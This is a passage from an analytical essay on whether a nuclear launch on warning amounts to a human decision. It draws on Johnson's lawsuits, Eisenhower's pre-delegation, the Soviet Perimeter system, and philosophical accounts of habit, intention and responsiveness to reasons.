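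Johnson sued Weinberger again. Judge Beezer's opinion in the later appeal opens with Johnson's allegation about "the implementation of United States strategic defense policy", by which Johnson meant launch on warning. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him on 27 June 1988 (Justia, *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*), this time on the ground that the question was political, as Penrose had argued three years earlier.

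On 1 May 1989 he sued a third time, this time targeting Strategic Air Command's chain of command for launching Minuteman and MX missiles, from its commander in chief, General Chain, down to the launch crews. In his own account of the suit in RISKS Digest, he called the crews' standing orders inherently reckless and dangerous, and alleged in particular that a mistaken computer prompt could set off an accidental launch.

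The standing orders challenged in the 1989 suit are a better target than a capability, because they bind particular people. Johnson had argued in 1984 that people had too little time to judge, but in 1989 he argued that the crews could not judge because their orders told them to launch at once on any valid order. An officer under such orders would be no freer to weigh the attack if he had an hour, so the 1989 argument is about automatic responses in general, and time plays only a small part in it. The suit also does not challenge the president's role, and if he had weighed the case before giving the order, the response as a whole would not be automatic.

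The government asked the court to dismiss this suit as well. A plaintiff in a federal court has to show that he has suffered a real injury or is about to. The government's lawyers argued that Johnson had only speculated that some officials might break the law, and that an allegation of high risk "does not move the allegation into the realm of injury in fact". It is unclear how the suit ended.

Neither suit against Weinberger reached the merits, and no witness testified about how many minutes a president has or what he would know by the end of them. Brisson had told the judges that they must treat the facts in the complaint as true, and that the government had not denied them. But courts follow that rule only to decide whether a case may go ahead, so it does not turn Johnson's claim about time into a finding. Because the courts never considered whether a launch on warning is a human decision,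 his defeats are not evidence against the claim either, and a defender of the first view can't cite them as support.

Courts are unlikely to take up Johnson's argument about launch on warning soon, so it has to be assessed without their help. In *Irving Sarnoff v. John B. Connally* (1972), years before Johnson sued, the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether Congress had unlawfully delegated the power to wage war in Southeast Asia to the executive. It later dismissed a suit by the Marshall Islands over the American duty to pursue nuclear disarmament, partly because the claims raised political questions, as Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit (2024) also applied the political question doctrine to a suit over American military support for Israel in Gaza.

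### Whether a hurried decision is still a decision

People may call a jury careless for convicting after ten minutes, but it has still reached a verdict. Critics of Johnson can likewise say that a president who approves a launch after six minutes has made a decision, though he may decide badly and will probably regret how little he knew.

The wording of the complaint strengthens the objection to Johnson's argument. He said there was no time for *competent* judgement, which suggests there might be time for incompetent judgement. The Constitution gives the president command, and he keeps it even when he uses it badly. Showing only that a president would judge poorly in the time available would give Johnson an excellent reason to change the policy, but no reason to think the president had lost command to a computer. That conclusion follows only if there is no judgement at all. Perhaps this is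 why the judge restated the theory so strongly. The stronger version misstates the complaint, but it would support Johnson's conclusion.

Nobody raised this objection with Brisson at the hearing, and Johnson doesn't seem to have answered it directly. Her closest answer is her remark that the president loses his ability to exercise discretion, which can be developed into a good reply.

Suppose the jury has ten minutes in all, and the clerk uses them to read out the charge. The jurors hear no witnesses and see no exhibits. They can still vote either way, but they have not judged the case, because they would have heard the same thing if the defendant were innocent. The short time matters because it kept out the evidence. Johnson could say the same of a president who hears that sensors report missiles, that the staff are confident, and that he has six minutes left. If he would hear the same words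 during a bad enough false alarm, he can still choose, but he has no way to make his choice depend on whether there is an attack.

This version is stronger than the one in the complaint. It explains why the fire officers in the previous section could make a fresh judgement in under a minute. They could see, hear and feel the fire, and their decisions changed when it behaved oddly. It also gives a better way to judge whether there is enough time, without setting a number of minutes. The test is whether anything that distinguishes a real attack from a false one can reach the person before he has to answer.

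But a jury that has heard no evidence can still acquit, and the jurors don't need long to notice that nobody has proved anything. A president could likewise realise within seconds that he can't tell whether the warning is true, and refuse to launch for that reason. Nigel Calder, a science writer whom Schaefer quotes, imagined a president who sees overwhelming electronic evidence of an attack and still declines to act until the warheads begin to explode, which is hardly an automatic response.

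Schaefer commented that this inhibition, which she called human wisdom, "would counter the entire purpose of launch on warning". She has a point, because a president who refuses whenever he can't be sure, and who never can be sure, will never launch on a warning. Any launches that do happen will have been approved by presidents who did not refuse on this ground and who, on Johnson's assumption, had no other way to tell whether the warning was real. The reply therefore leaves Johnson with a narrower conclusion than the one he took to court. The president's power to refuse may be real, but any launch that followed a warning would be one that nobody had judged on the facts.

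The argument then depends on the assumption that no useful information can reach the president in time, which may be too strong, because he knows some things before the warning arrives. If relations with the other country are calm when the sensors report an all-out attack, he already has a reason to doubt the report. In a severe crisis he would have less reason to doubt it, and he might approve a response he would otherwise have refused. His answer would then depend on the facts to some extent, although he would be most likely to accept a false alarm if it came during a crisis.

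The president's agents are a bigger problem for Johnson, because his claim covered them too. He attached the Senate report on the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 to his complaint, and Brisson read from it to show how often warnings occur. Sensors had prompted 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months. None led to a launch, so somebody must have judged, or at least checked, the signals and found them harmless. The senators expected more false alerts and said the country would have to rely on "the collective judgment of the people manning the system". Schaefer notes that when a training program made the warning computers show a mass attack in November 1979, staff found the error within six minutes.

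Johnson could answer that these were the easy cases, since a routine sensor signal is very different from a convincing picture of hundreds of incoming missiles, and six minutes is a large part of the time before a submarine's missile lands. He could also say that officers who are calm on an ordinary night might be less sceptical when they expect an attack. Both answers are plausible, and they show that much of his claim is about what warning staff can find out and how quickly. He asserted that part in one sentence of his complaint and never had the chance to prove it.

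## The view that the decision was made when the procedure was written

The Ninth Circuit judge was restating Clifford Johnson's charge against the president when he said in 1985 that deciding to implement launch on warning "is in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat". People who hold the third view find the same thought reassuring. They accept that a launch may be automatic but say it is still under human control, because people decided beforehand when it should happen.

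Someone who sets up a standing order at his bank has decided to pay his rent on the first of each month. When a payment goes out, he may be asleep, and nobody at the bank considers whether it is a good idea. Although the payment is automatic, the decision is still his, and it would be odd to say that a computer had decided to pay his landlord.

The third view holds only if an identifiable person made an identifiable choice, as someone does when setting up a standing order. With a weapon, that choice can be hard to find. When the government's lawyer said that Congress had approved the capability by funding it, a judge replied that appropriating money is not approval of anything. A country can acquire radars, fast missiles and checklists over many years, each for its own reasons, without anyone deciding that a warning should start a war.

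### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined the purest case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine could destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer linked to sensors all over the United States. They would program the computer to set off the machine if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

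In this case, people choose the trigger and the response and switch the machine on before the attack. After that nobody decides anything, so the response is both automatic and mechanised.

Kahn did not want anyone to build the Doomsday Machine. He used it to test strategists' stated requirements for a deterrent, and it met most of them very well, since it was terrifying and no enemy could hope that hesitation would prevent retaliation. But he thought that if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and do so too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. So Kahn, who invented the clearest example of deciding in advance, did not regard it as adequate control.

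### Eisenhower's instructions

Pre-delegation gives people the roles that Kahn gave to sensors and a computer. On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, and officials revised the detailed instructions until May 1960. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, names the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among those commanders. They could act in response to attacks such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack on the country, or a major assault on an area abroad occupied by large American forces. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place.

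Eisenhower therefore decided in advance who could fire and after what kind of attack. The commander still had to decide whether such an attack had happened and whether to fire at all, because Eisenhower had given permission, not an order. A commander who weighed those questions would have made a fresh judgement. Pre-delegation by itself moves the judgement from the president to somebody else, and the response becomes automatic only if that person fires whenever the conditions hold. The National Security Archive thought presidents had come close to this in one case, the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers.

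The conditions for retaliation were stricter. One paragraph of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case in which a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred" and the commander could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs. He had to authenticate the attack by procedures the president had approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A new decision that day could therefore turn back bomber crews who had set off under a decision made years earlier.

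Eisenhower seems to have doubted that wording alone could settle every case. In 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. In 1959, according to Burr, he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

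### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could order a reply, but they did not want to give their generals that authority in advance. Bruce Blair (2014), a former Minuteman officer, calls pre-delegation anathema to their centralised political culture. They built Perimeter (or Perimetr) instead. Its command missiles would fly over the missile fields and transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing the crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, a rocket from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then left its silo for a target area in Kamchatka (Blair 1993, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*).

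*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the best recent account of the procedure. In peacetime the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the political and military leaders hold a conference call and may issue a *preliminary command*, which opens the channels that a launch order would use. They then wait for confirmation, normally a nuclear explosion on their own territory, before deciding whether to retaliate.

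The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order the launch if the leaders cannot. The post must first establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.

This arrangement could lead to retaliation that the leaders never decided on. The preliminary command is not a launch order, so, as Podvig notes, the threshold for giving it is not prohibitively high. Leaders could reasonably give it as a precaution and expect to make the real decision later. But if they died in the next ten minutes, before making that decision, the staff of the reserve post might take the precaution as the leaders' decision to retaliate.

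It therefore matters what those staff are free to do, but the evidence is poor. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and he wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but not impossible. Later writers have given the team a larger role. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers waiting underground. In Imbrie and Buchanan's *Hitting the Books*, a junior officer in the bunker makes the decision to launch.

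Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described a system with no such officer. In his account, which Rijmenants (2010) summarises in *Dead Hand Revealed*, a flash, a tremor or radiation launches the command missiles once the leaders have lifted a block. But Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, told the Pentagon contractor John Hines in 1993 that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it and that it "was never realized". The record in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, is based on Hines's notes, not a tape.

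A document from 1985 supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a Central Committee official, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces the complaint. Belyakov would hardly have made it if the system had already been in service, so Kataev may have been describing a design or a proposal.

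Podvig concludes that the Soviet system, Perimeter, never worked in the fully automatic mode, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Yet he also writes that nobody knows how much autonomy the operators had. So there is fairly good evidence that Perimeter included people, but much weaker evidence that they could refuse to launch. If Blair's team only carried out mechanical procedures, its members would be in the same position as the launch crew that turns its keys on any valid order.

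### Reasons for deciding in advance

People who are to decide calmly about nuclear war will probably have to do so before one starts. Eisenhower's officials spent about three years on their instructions. They could imagine different attacks, argue about a phrase and correct it the following month. A president who has just heard of incoming missiles can do none of this, and may not be in a fit state to try. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise and wanted the defence minister to confirm that it was an exercise.

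Another advantage of deciding in advance is that the response depends less on who happens to be on duty. Stanislav Petrov, who rejected the false Soviet alarm of 1983, was the only officer at his station with a civilian education, and he believed that most of his colleagues would not have rejected it.

But the same night also shows that consistency is worth having only if the people who wrote the rule were right about the case. According to Imbrie and Buchanan, Soviet protocol required Petrov to rely on his computer's readings, and the computer reported an attack with its highest level of confidence. Officers who followed the protocol consistently would have relayed the false alarm every time.

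The third reason, which is behind Thomas Schelling's black box, is that an enemy may not believe a threat from a leader who can still reconsider, especially if a nuclear war would destroy both countries. Kahn compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver tears off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve. The first driver has made a decision that helps him only because he can no longer change it.

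Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read about an imaginary 2030 scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and then threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. A randomly chosen group read that an automated system would launch the attack if its sensors detected an intervention, and the rest read that people would control the attack. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians were nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it any more believable.

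This result is strange if automation works by making threats credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, and so more cautious, when the threat came from an automated system. The researchers also told people that the system existed. A real government would have to convince an enemy, who would know that the government had reasons to bluff.

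Credibility cannot be the reason for a secret system. Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary, but according to Podvig the Soviet Union never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States. Perimeter may have had a different benefit. A former Soviet colonel quoted by Imbrie and Buchanan praised it for taking a unique responsibility away from politicians and the military. Leaders who trust that somebody will retaliate even if they are dead have less reason to fire on a warning. They can wait to find out whether the warning is true, so a decision made in advance can leave more time for a fresh judgement.

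### Intending to retaliate and having reason to

The driver without a steering wheel would presumably want to be able to swerve if the other car kept coming. Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher, examined this situation in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose that a country can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, that this intention is very likely to work, and that retaliation would kill a great many innocent people. Forming the intention then seems right. But if the attack comes anyway, deterrence has failed, and the country's leader has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

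Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to perform. Usually the reasons for intending an act are the reasons for doing it. A person intends to see the dentist because the visit will do him good. With deterrence, the good comes from the intention, and if all goes well nobody performs the act.

He also concluded that a rational and morally good leader who understood all this could not form the intention, because the leader would know that he would have no good reason to act on it when the time came. To form it, the leader might have to deliberately corrupt himself by becoming someone who would retaliate.

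A doomsday machine would spare Kavka's leader the trouble. But this makes the third view less comforting, because a sound decision to adopt the rule doesn't show that the people who adopted it would choose to launch when the time came. They may need the rule because they would choose otherwise. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party does so because he expects his judgement to get worse, whereas Kavka's leader gives up the later choice even though he expects his later judgement to be right.

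Retaliation might still do some good, for instance by destroying missiles that the enemy has held back. But whether it would do enough good to justify the deaths depends on what the enemy has fired and what he has left, which the planner does not know when he writes the rule.

Kavka's problem would remain even if Perimeter's officers were free to decide. One veteran of the Soviet system told the journalist David Hoffman, for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), that an officer in the bunker might well refuse to launch, because half the world would already be gone and he would see no sense in destroying the other half.

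### The drunk driver

A driver is too drunk to brake in time when a cyclist crosses the road. He cannot avoid the crash at that moment, but we still blame him, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this *tracing*, since they trace his responsibility for the crash back to an earlier moment when he had control and could foresee the danger. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza rely on the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a widely cited account of moral responsibility.

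People who hold the third view can treat a launch the same way. The president may have no time to judge the warning, but the officials who wrote the procedure had plenty of time and knew what it could lead to.

Tracing has a limit. As the philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), people often could not have foreseen, when they made a choice, what it would lead to. If someone had secretly put vodka in the driver's orange juice, there would be no earlier choice to blame him for. The people who write a launch-on-warning procedure do not have this excuse. They may not foresee the particular fault that makes a computer report missiles, but everyone in the field knows that warning systems produce false alarms. If a false alarm led to a launch, the people who wrote the procedure would deserve serious blame.

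But nobody would say the drunk driver's car was under human control. We blame him for an earlier choice because he had lost control by the time of the crash. He is responsible for something he did not control, like the ship's captain who was asleep during a collision. The same would be true of whoever is held responsible for an automatic launch.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the third view a better defence in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). *Meaningful human control* is the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon for its use to be their decision. They do not think this always requires a person at the controls. Instead, they set two conditions that must both be met.

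The first condition, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A thermostat does this on a small scale. Its owner wants a warm room, and the heating comes on when the room is cold, whether or not he is at home. If he moves the thermostat next to the oven, the heating responds to the temperature there instead of the temperature of the room. He then has less control over the heating, even though he chose every setting himself.

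The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold him responsible for those effects. This is stricter than the version in the drunk driver case, because such a person must be in place before anything goes wrong.

Launch on warning has trouble with tracking. Its designers want the missiles to launch if and only if there is an attack, but a satellite detects heat and light, which usually, but not always, come from a missile. Tracking fails when the response follows the sensor in one of the exceptions. Another reason to hold back is that an attack may look like an accident. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they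 would have taken it for an accident. A procedure responds to that reason only if its writers anticipated it or somebody in the chain can still take it into account.

The people in the chain matter to tracking only for what they add. An officer who can recognise a false alarm makes the whole system follow the facts more closely, but if an officer approves everything on his screen, the system tracks only as well as its sensors do.

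Tracing is easier to satisfy, though not trivial. It requires one person who has enough of the relevant knowledge, so knowledge spread over ten people does not meet the condition. The president knows what a launch would do and that he would answer for it, but he may know little about how a warning satellite can fail. An engineer who knows that in detail had no part in choosing the war plan. A government could fix this by briefing the president properly.

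Even so, a well-informed president who accepted full responsibility could approve a launch on a false alarm. That launch would pass the tracing test but fail the tracking test. On this account, making the decision in advance amounts to control only if the decision keeps producing what the people who made it wanted when they are no longer there to check.

### The case that the authors could not see

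The tenant with the standing order may move out in February and forget to cancel it. The bank will pay his old landlord in March, as he instructed. He had decided on a class of payments, and that class included one he did not want.

Eisenhower's instructions had a similar problem. One of their conditions was that a commander could not reach his superiors. Lost contact must have sounded like a sign of war in Washington, but it was routine in the Pacific. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the command arrangements there as an analyst, later reported that Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Felt had also passed the authority down to commanders below him, whose links to Hawaii regularly failed too. This delegation came close to what Eisenhower had called getting pretty far out. An attack still had to occur before anyone could fire,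 so the broken links alone would not have started a war, but they removed one of the safeguards for some hours a day.

The people who write a rule may also leave office before anyone applies it. The documents reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions. If a commander had acted on them in 1965, it would be hard to say whose decision that was. Johnson would have been responsible because he could have revoked them, but the officials who had thought hardest about the wording had worked for Eisenhower.

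People who hold the third view can reply that these arguments count against broad or neglected rules, and that a government can write narrow rules and review them. According to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft of February 1957 limited commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and required them to report to the president immediately. Perimeter's reserve post could act only after a preliminary command, nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Each added condition rules out some responses that the people who wrote the rule would not have wanted.

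Limits of place and time can narrow the rule even further. Some states and campaigners want the law to require such limits. Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to search a small stretch of open sea for twenty minutes, having just checked that the only ship there is an enemy warship. The crew has decided in advance, but very little can arrive that it has not considered. If the crew narrowed the rule to this ship and this minute, the rule would barely differ from a fresh judgement of the target.

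This is a good reply, and it probably succeeds for some conventional weapons. It works only if the people who write the procedure know which facts separate the cases where they want the system to act from those where they don't, and the system can detect those facts. With launch on warning, the most important fact is whether the reported missiles exist. Limiting the rule to a week of severe crisis does not help much, since a false alarm can still occur then. The procedure could require a nuclear explosion first, as the Soviet one normally did. That would deal with most false alarms, but it would no longer be launch on warning.

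## How philosophers separate a decision from an automatic act

If a rule written in advance cannot sort real attacks from false alarms, a person has to do it when the warning arrives. Suppose an officer at a warning centre sees missiles in flight on his screen and has four minutes to decide whether the warning is real. His checklist requires him to confirm that nobody is running a test, that the satellite and the radar agree, and that the data links are working. All three check out, so he approves the warning as real. His side could not have launched a missile without that approval.

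A film of those four minutes would not show whether the officer made a decision or acted automatically. Philosophers and psychologists have distinguished the two in several ways, and whether he counts as having decided can depend on which distinction is used.

### Habit and intelligence

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote that someone who acts from blind habit does so automatically, "without having to mind what he is doing". Most adults walk along a pavement this way, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark tests his footing, stays ready for emergencies and tries not to repeat a mistake. Each habitual act is a replica of the last, whereas the mountaineer is still learning as he walks.

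According to Ryle, the mountaineer can step intelligently without thinking first. Ryle agreed that people often plan before they act, but he rejected the idea that an intelligent act needs an earlier act of thinking to guide it, which he called the "intellectualist legend". Thinking about what to do is itself something people can do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed intelligent thought beforehand, that thought would need more thought before it, and nobody would ever get started.

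This supports the view that four minutes can be enough. The officer need not have stopped to deliberate, any more than the fire officers who recognised a situation and acted within a minute. But it is awkward for the view that the decision was made when the procedure was written. Ryle observed that a person can plan shrewdly and perform stupidly. "What distinguishes sensible from silly operations is not their parentage but their procedure," he wrote. On this account, however carefully a committee wrote a checklist, its care does not make the officer's use of it intelligent.

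Ryle distinguished drill from training. A recruit learns to slope arms (rest his rifle on his shoulder) by drill, repeating the motions until he can do them in his sleep. Marksmanship and map-reading take training, which includes a lot of drill but also develops the soldier's own judgement through criticism and example. Nobody can tell from one bull's eye whether he was skilled or lucky. To judge whether he could hit it again if the wind got up or the target moved, we look at his other shots, his record and the advice he gives his neighbour.

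Like a single shot, one approval doesn't show whether the officer was minding what he did or acting from habit. Suppose that all three items had checked out but the screen had shown only two missiles, probably too few for a real nuclear attack, and that nothing on the list covered this. Ryle described a careful driver who is ready for a runaway donkey even though he hasn't foreseen one. If the officer would have noticed that two missiles were too few and hesitated, then he was minding what he did even on a night when nothing odd turned up. If he would have ticked the same three boxes and approved, he was acting from habit.

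An officer could also be alert about one thing and not another. Some officers may be quick to spot a dead data link but never wonder whether the attack is real. They run the checklist intelligently but do not judge the attack at all. Anyone applying Ryle's distinction must therefore first say what the officer was supposed to be doing.

### The question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe, another British philosopher, made the description of an act central to her account of intention. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a certain sense, where an answer gives a reason for acting and not only a cause. Someone who has knocked a cup off a table may explain that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. That explains why the cup fell, but it was not his reason for knocking it off. A killer who says "He killed my father"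 does give a reason, although he too mentions a past event. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social", since it begins with a question that one person can put to another.

The question also does not apply if the person can truthfully say, "I was not aware I was doing that." A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of a single action, and the man may know what he is doing under some of them but not others. If he does not know that the plank is Smith's, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

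If we ask the officer why he approved the warning, he will say that both sensors reported missiles, or that he had completed the checklist. Either answer is a reason, so his approval was intentional. It would not have been if the siren had made him jump and hit the key, or if a seizure had moved his hand (criminal law allows a defence of automatism in some such cases). But a launch crew that turns its keys on any valid order also acts intentionally, because "the order was valid" is a reason. An act can therefore be intentional without involving fresh judgement. Defenders of the first view are right that a person acted on purpose, and their critics can agree without changing their position.

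Now suppose that the alarm was false. By approving the warning, the officer also helped to start an unprovoked nuclear war. If asked why he did that, he could truthfully reply that he did not know he was doing it, so his act was not intentional under that description. He decided to confirm an attack, but nobody decided to start an unprovoked war. Anyone who says that a human being decided on the launch should therefore say what that person decided.

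### Four features that come apart

Psychologists long sorted mental processes into two kinds, automatic and controlled. Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, argued that this was too simple for most social behaviour and broke automaticity into four features. A process may be automatic because the person is unaware of it (awareness), did not mean to start it (intention), needs very little attention to carry it out (efficiency) or cannot stop it (control). A process may have some of these features without the others.

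A driver on a familiar road changes gear with almost no attention and can hold a conversation throughout. His gear changes are automatic in the sense that they are efficient. But he set out intentionally, and he can still control his gear changes and pull over when he likes.

The officer's result is also mixed. He starts the checklist on purpose, knows that he is reading it, and can stop halfway through. But he may not know what is influencing him. If a colleague sounds certain that the attack is real, the officer may read an ambiguous radar report as confirmation and believe that he is only looking at the radar. After hundreds of drills, the three items will take little of his attention. He could use the rest to notice something odd, or his mind could wander.

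Bargh also classified automatic processes by what sets them off. Preconscious processes need only a trigger in the environment, as when a person likes or dislikes a face at first sight. Goal-dependent ones happen only when the person already has some purpose. The officer's fright at the siren is probably preconscious, while his checklist routine depends on a goal, since he would start it only if he was trying to assess a warning. Both could happen in the same four minutes, so it rarely helps to call the episode automatic without saying which part one means.

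None of the four features is quite the same as a lack of fresh judgement. A novice might read every item on the screen twice. He is aware of what he is doing, intends to do it, gives it his full attention and could stop. But if he would approve whatever the screen showed, his response is automatic in the sense that matters for human control. An experienced colleague might reject a false alarm in two seconds without being able to explain how he knew it was false. His judgement is efficient and largely unconscious, which makes it automatic in two of Bargh's senses, but it still depends on the facts.

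### Whether other facts would have changed the act

Fischer and Ravizza, who also use the tracing principle to explain why we blame the drunk driver, give an account of control that can distinguish the novice from his colleague. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that control depends on whether the process behind an act responds to reasons. They call this process a mechanism, though it may simply be thinking something over. A person has *guidance control* of an action if it comes from his own mechanism and that mechanism is responsive enough to reasons.

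One possible standard for responsiveness to reasons is that the person would act differently whenever he had sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza think this is too strong a condition for moral responsibility, because it would excuse anyone who knew what he ought to do but was too weak-willed to do it. A much weaker standard requires only one possible situation in which he would have sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. They consider this too weak. An officer could meet it if he would approve every warning except one that would lead to a strike on the city where his daughter lived, even if he never responded to signs of a false alarm.

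Fischer and Ravizza's own standard lies in between. They distinguish recognising a reason (receptivity) from choosing in accordance with it (reactivity), and they demand more of the first. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), the mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons but need only be weakly reactive to them. "Regularly" means that the reasons a person recognises must make sense as a pattern. If the officer would count a report of two missiles as a ground for doubt but not a report of one, he is not regularly receptive, even though he gets one of the cases right.

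For the officer, the most important reason is evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the radar had shown an empty sky. The process behind his approval was responsive to that evidence if he would have rejected the warning, but not if he would have assumed that the radar was broken and approved anyway. The four minutes and his state of mind matter only insofar as they affect what he would have done.

We have to ask this about the process that actually led to the approval. Perhaps the officer would have rejected the warning if a colleague had interrupted him and made him think. But he would then have been thinking instead of running down the list, so his good judgment in that case is no evidence that his use of the list was responsive. An officer may be excellent at judging warnings and still not use that ability when it is needed.

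A checklist can also make someone responsive to reasons he never thinks about. If he follows this one faithfully, he will stop a warning that comes from a test tape or a faulty satellite, even if he is thinking about something else. He would be acting from habit by Ryle's standard, but he might have some control by Fischer and Ravizza's, since he responds to several good reasons in a sensible pattern. Ryle's standard seems the better guide here, because the list covers only the faults its writers thought of, and the next false alarm may come from one they missed.

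*Revising Reasons Reactivity* reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's objection that weak reactivity is too low a requirement. Suppose the officer recognises every sign of a false alarm and understands what each one means, but cannot bring himself to depart from procedure unless a general tells him to. He is regularly receptive to reasons, and he is weakly reactive to them because he would act on them in that one situation. If he approves a false alarm, it may be fair to blame him, because he knew better. But it would be odd to say that he gave anyone control over the missiles, since nothing he noticed affected whether they were launched. Human control of a weapon requires people who reliably act on the reasons they recognise, which is more than Fischer and Ravizza require for blame.

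The table applies the four accounts to two versions of the officer, both of whom approve the warning on the night.

| | Would have stopped for signs of a false alarm, on the list or not | Would have approved whatever the screen showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Intelligent | Habit, as far as the attack is concerned |
| Anscombe | Intentional | Intentional |
| Bargh | Could be automatic in some senses | Could be controlled in every sense |
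| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsive to reasons | Not responsive to the reason that matters most |

### Organisations that run on routines

An officer at a warning centre is part of a large organisation, and the American political scientist John Steinbruner argued that organisations often act without anyone working out where their actions will lead. His book *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974) distinguishes analytic decision-making from cybernetic decision-making. (Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback.) An analytic decision-maker compares the likely outcomes of his options and picks the best. A cybernetic one monitors a few signals and has a set response to each. For example, a shopkeeper might order more soup whenever he is down to two tins. He doesn't need to forecast demand as long as his customers keep buying soup at about the same rate.

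Steinbruner came to security policy from cognitive psychology. In a preface to a later edition of *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision*, he recalled being astonished that deterrence doctrine rested on an idealised picture of the human mind. He accepted that nuclear weapons probably deter leaders who calculate, but he worried that in a severe crisis, set responses might govern forces on alert more than anyone's calculation would. One country takes what it regards as a prudent precaution. The other country's sensors detect it, and its procedures require a precaution in return. The two countries could set off a catastrophe that neither had intended or expected.

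Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, explained why central commanders might lose control of their forces. In peacetime, armed forces mainly try to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which outside observers call *negative control*. But if they kept these strict procedures in a crisis, they would risk being unable to respond, because an enemy could knock out the command system with between 1 and 5 per cent of its arsenal. So they also practise *positive control*, which means ensuring that orders to fire reach units and are carried out. A crisis shifts the balance towards positive control. Formal alert procedures cover part of that shift, but the rest depends on how local commanders respond to their circumstances, and nobody can know the full effect in advance.

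Steinbruner's evidence came from two crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's executive committee tried to keep tight control of events. But the US Navy conducted large anti-submarine operations under its own rules of engagement without the committee's advance knowledge, and an American reconnaissance plane entered Soviet airspace without authorisation. In the Middle East crisis of 1973, officials ordered an alert as a secret diplomatic signal, not realising that American forces could not go on alert without the public finding out.

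These examples are good evidence that leaders lose track of what their forces are doing, but much weaker evidence that nobody was exercising judgment. The naval commanders in 1962 presumably thought hard about the submarines they were hunting. Steinbruner did not consider either crisis directly relevant to the forces of the 1980s, which were larger and more tightly integrated. Still, his theory adds another way a response can be automatic as a whole: nobody may have the task of asking whether both sides' precautions are adding up to a war.

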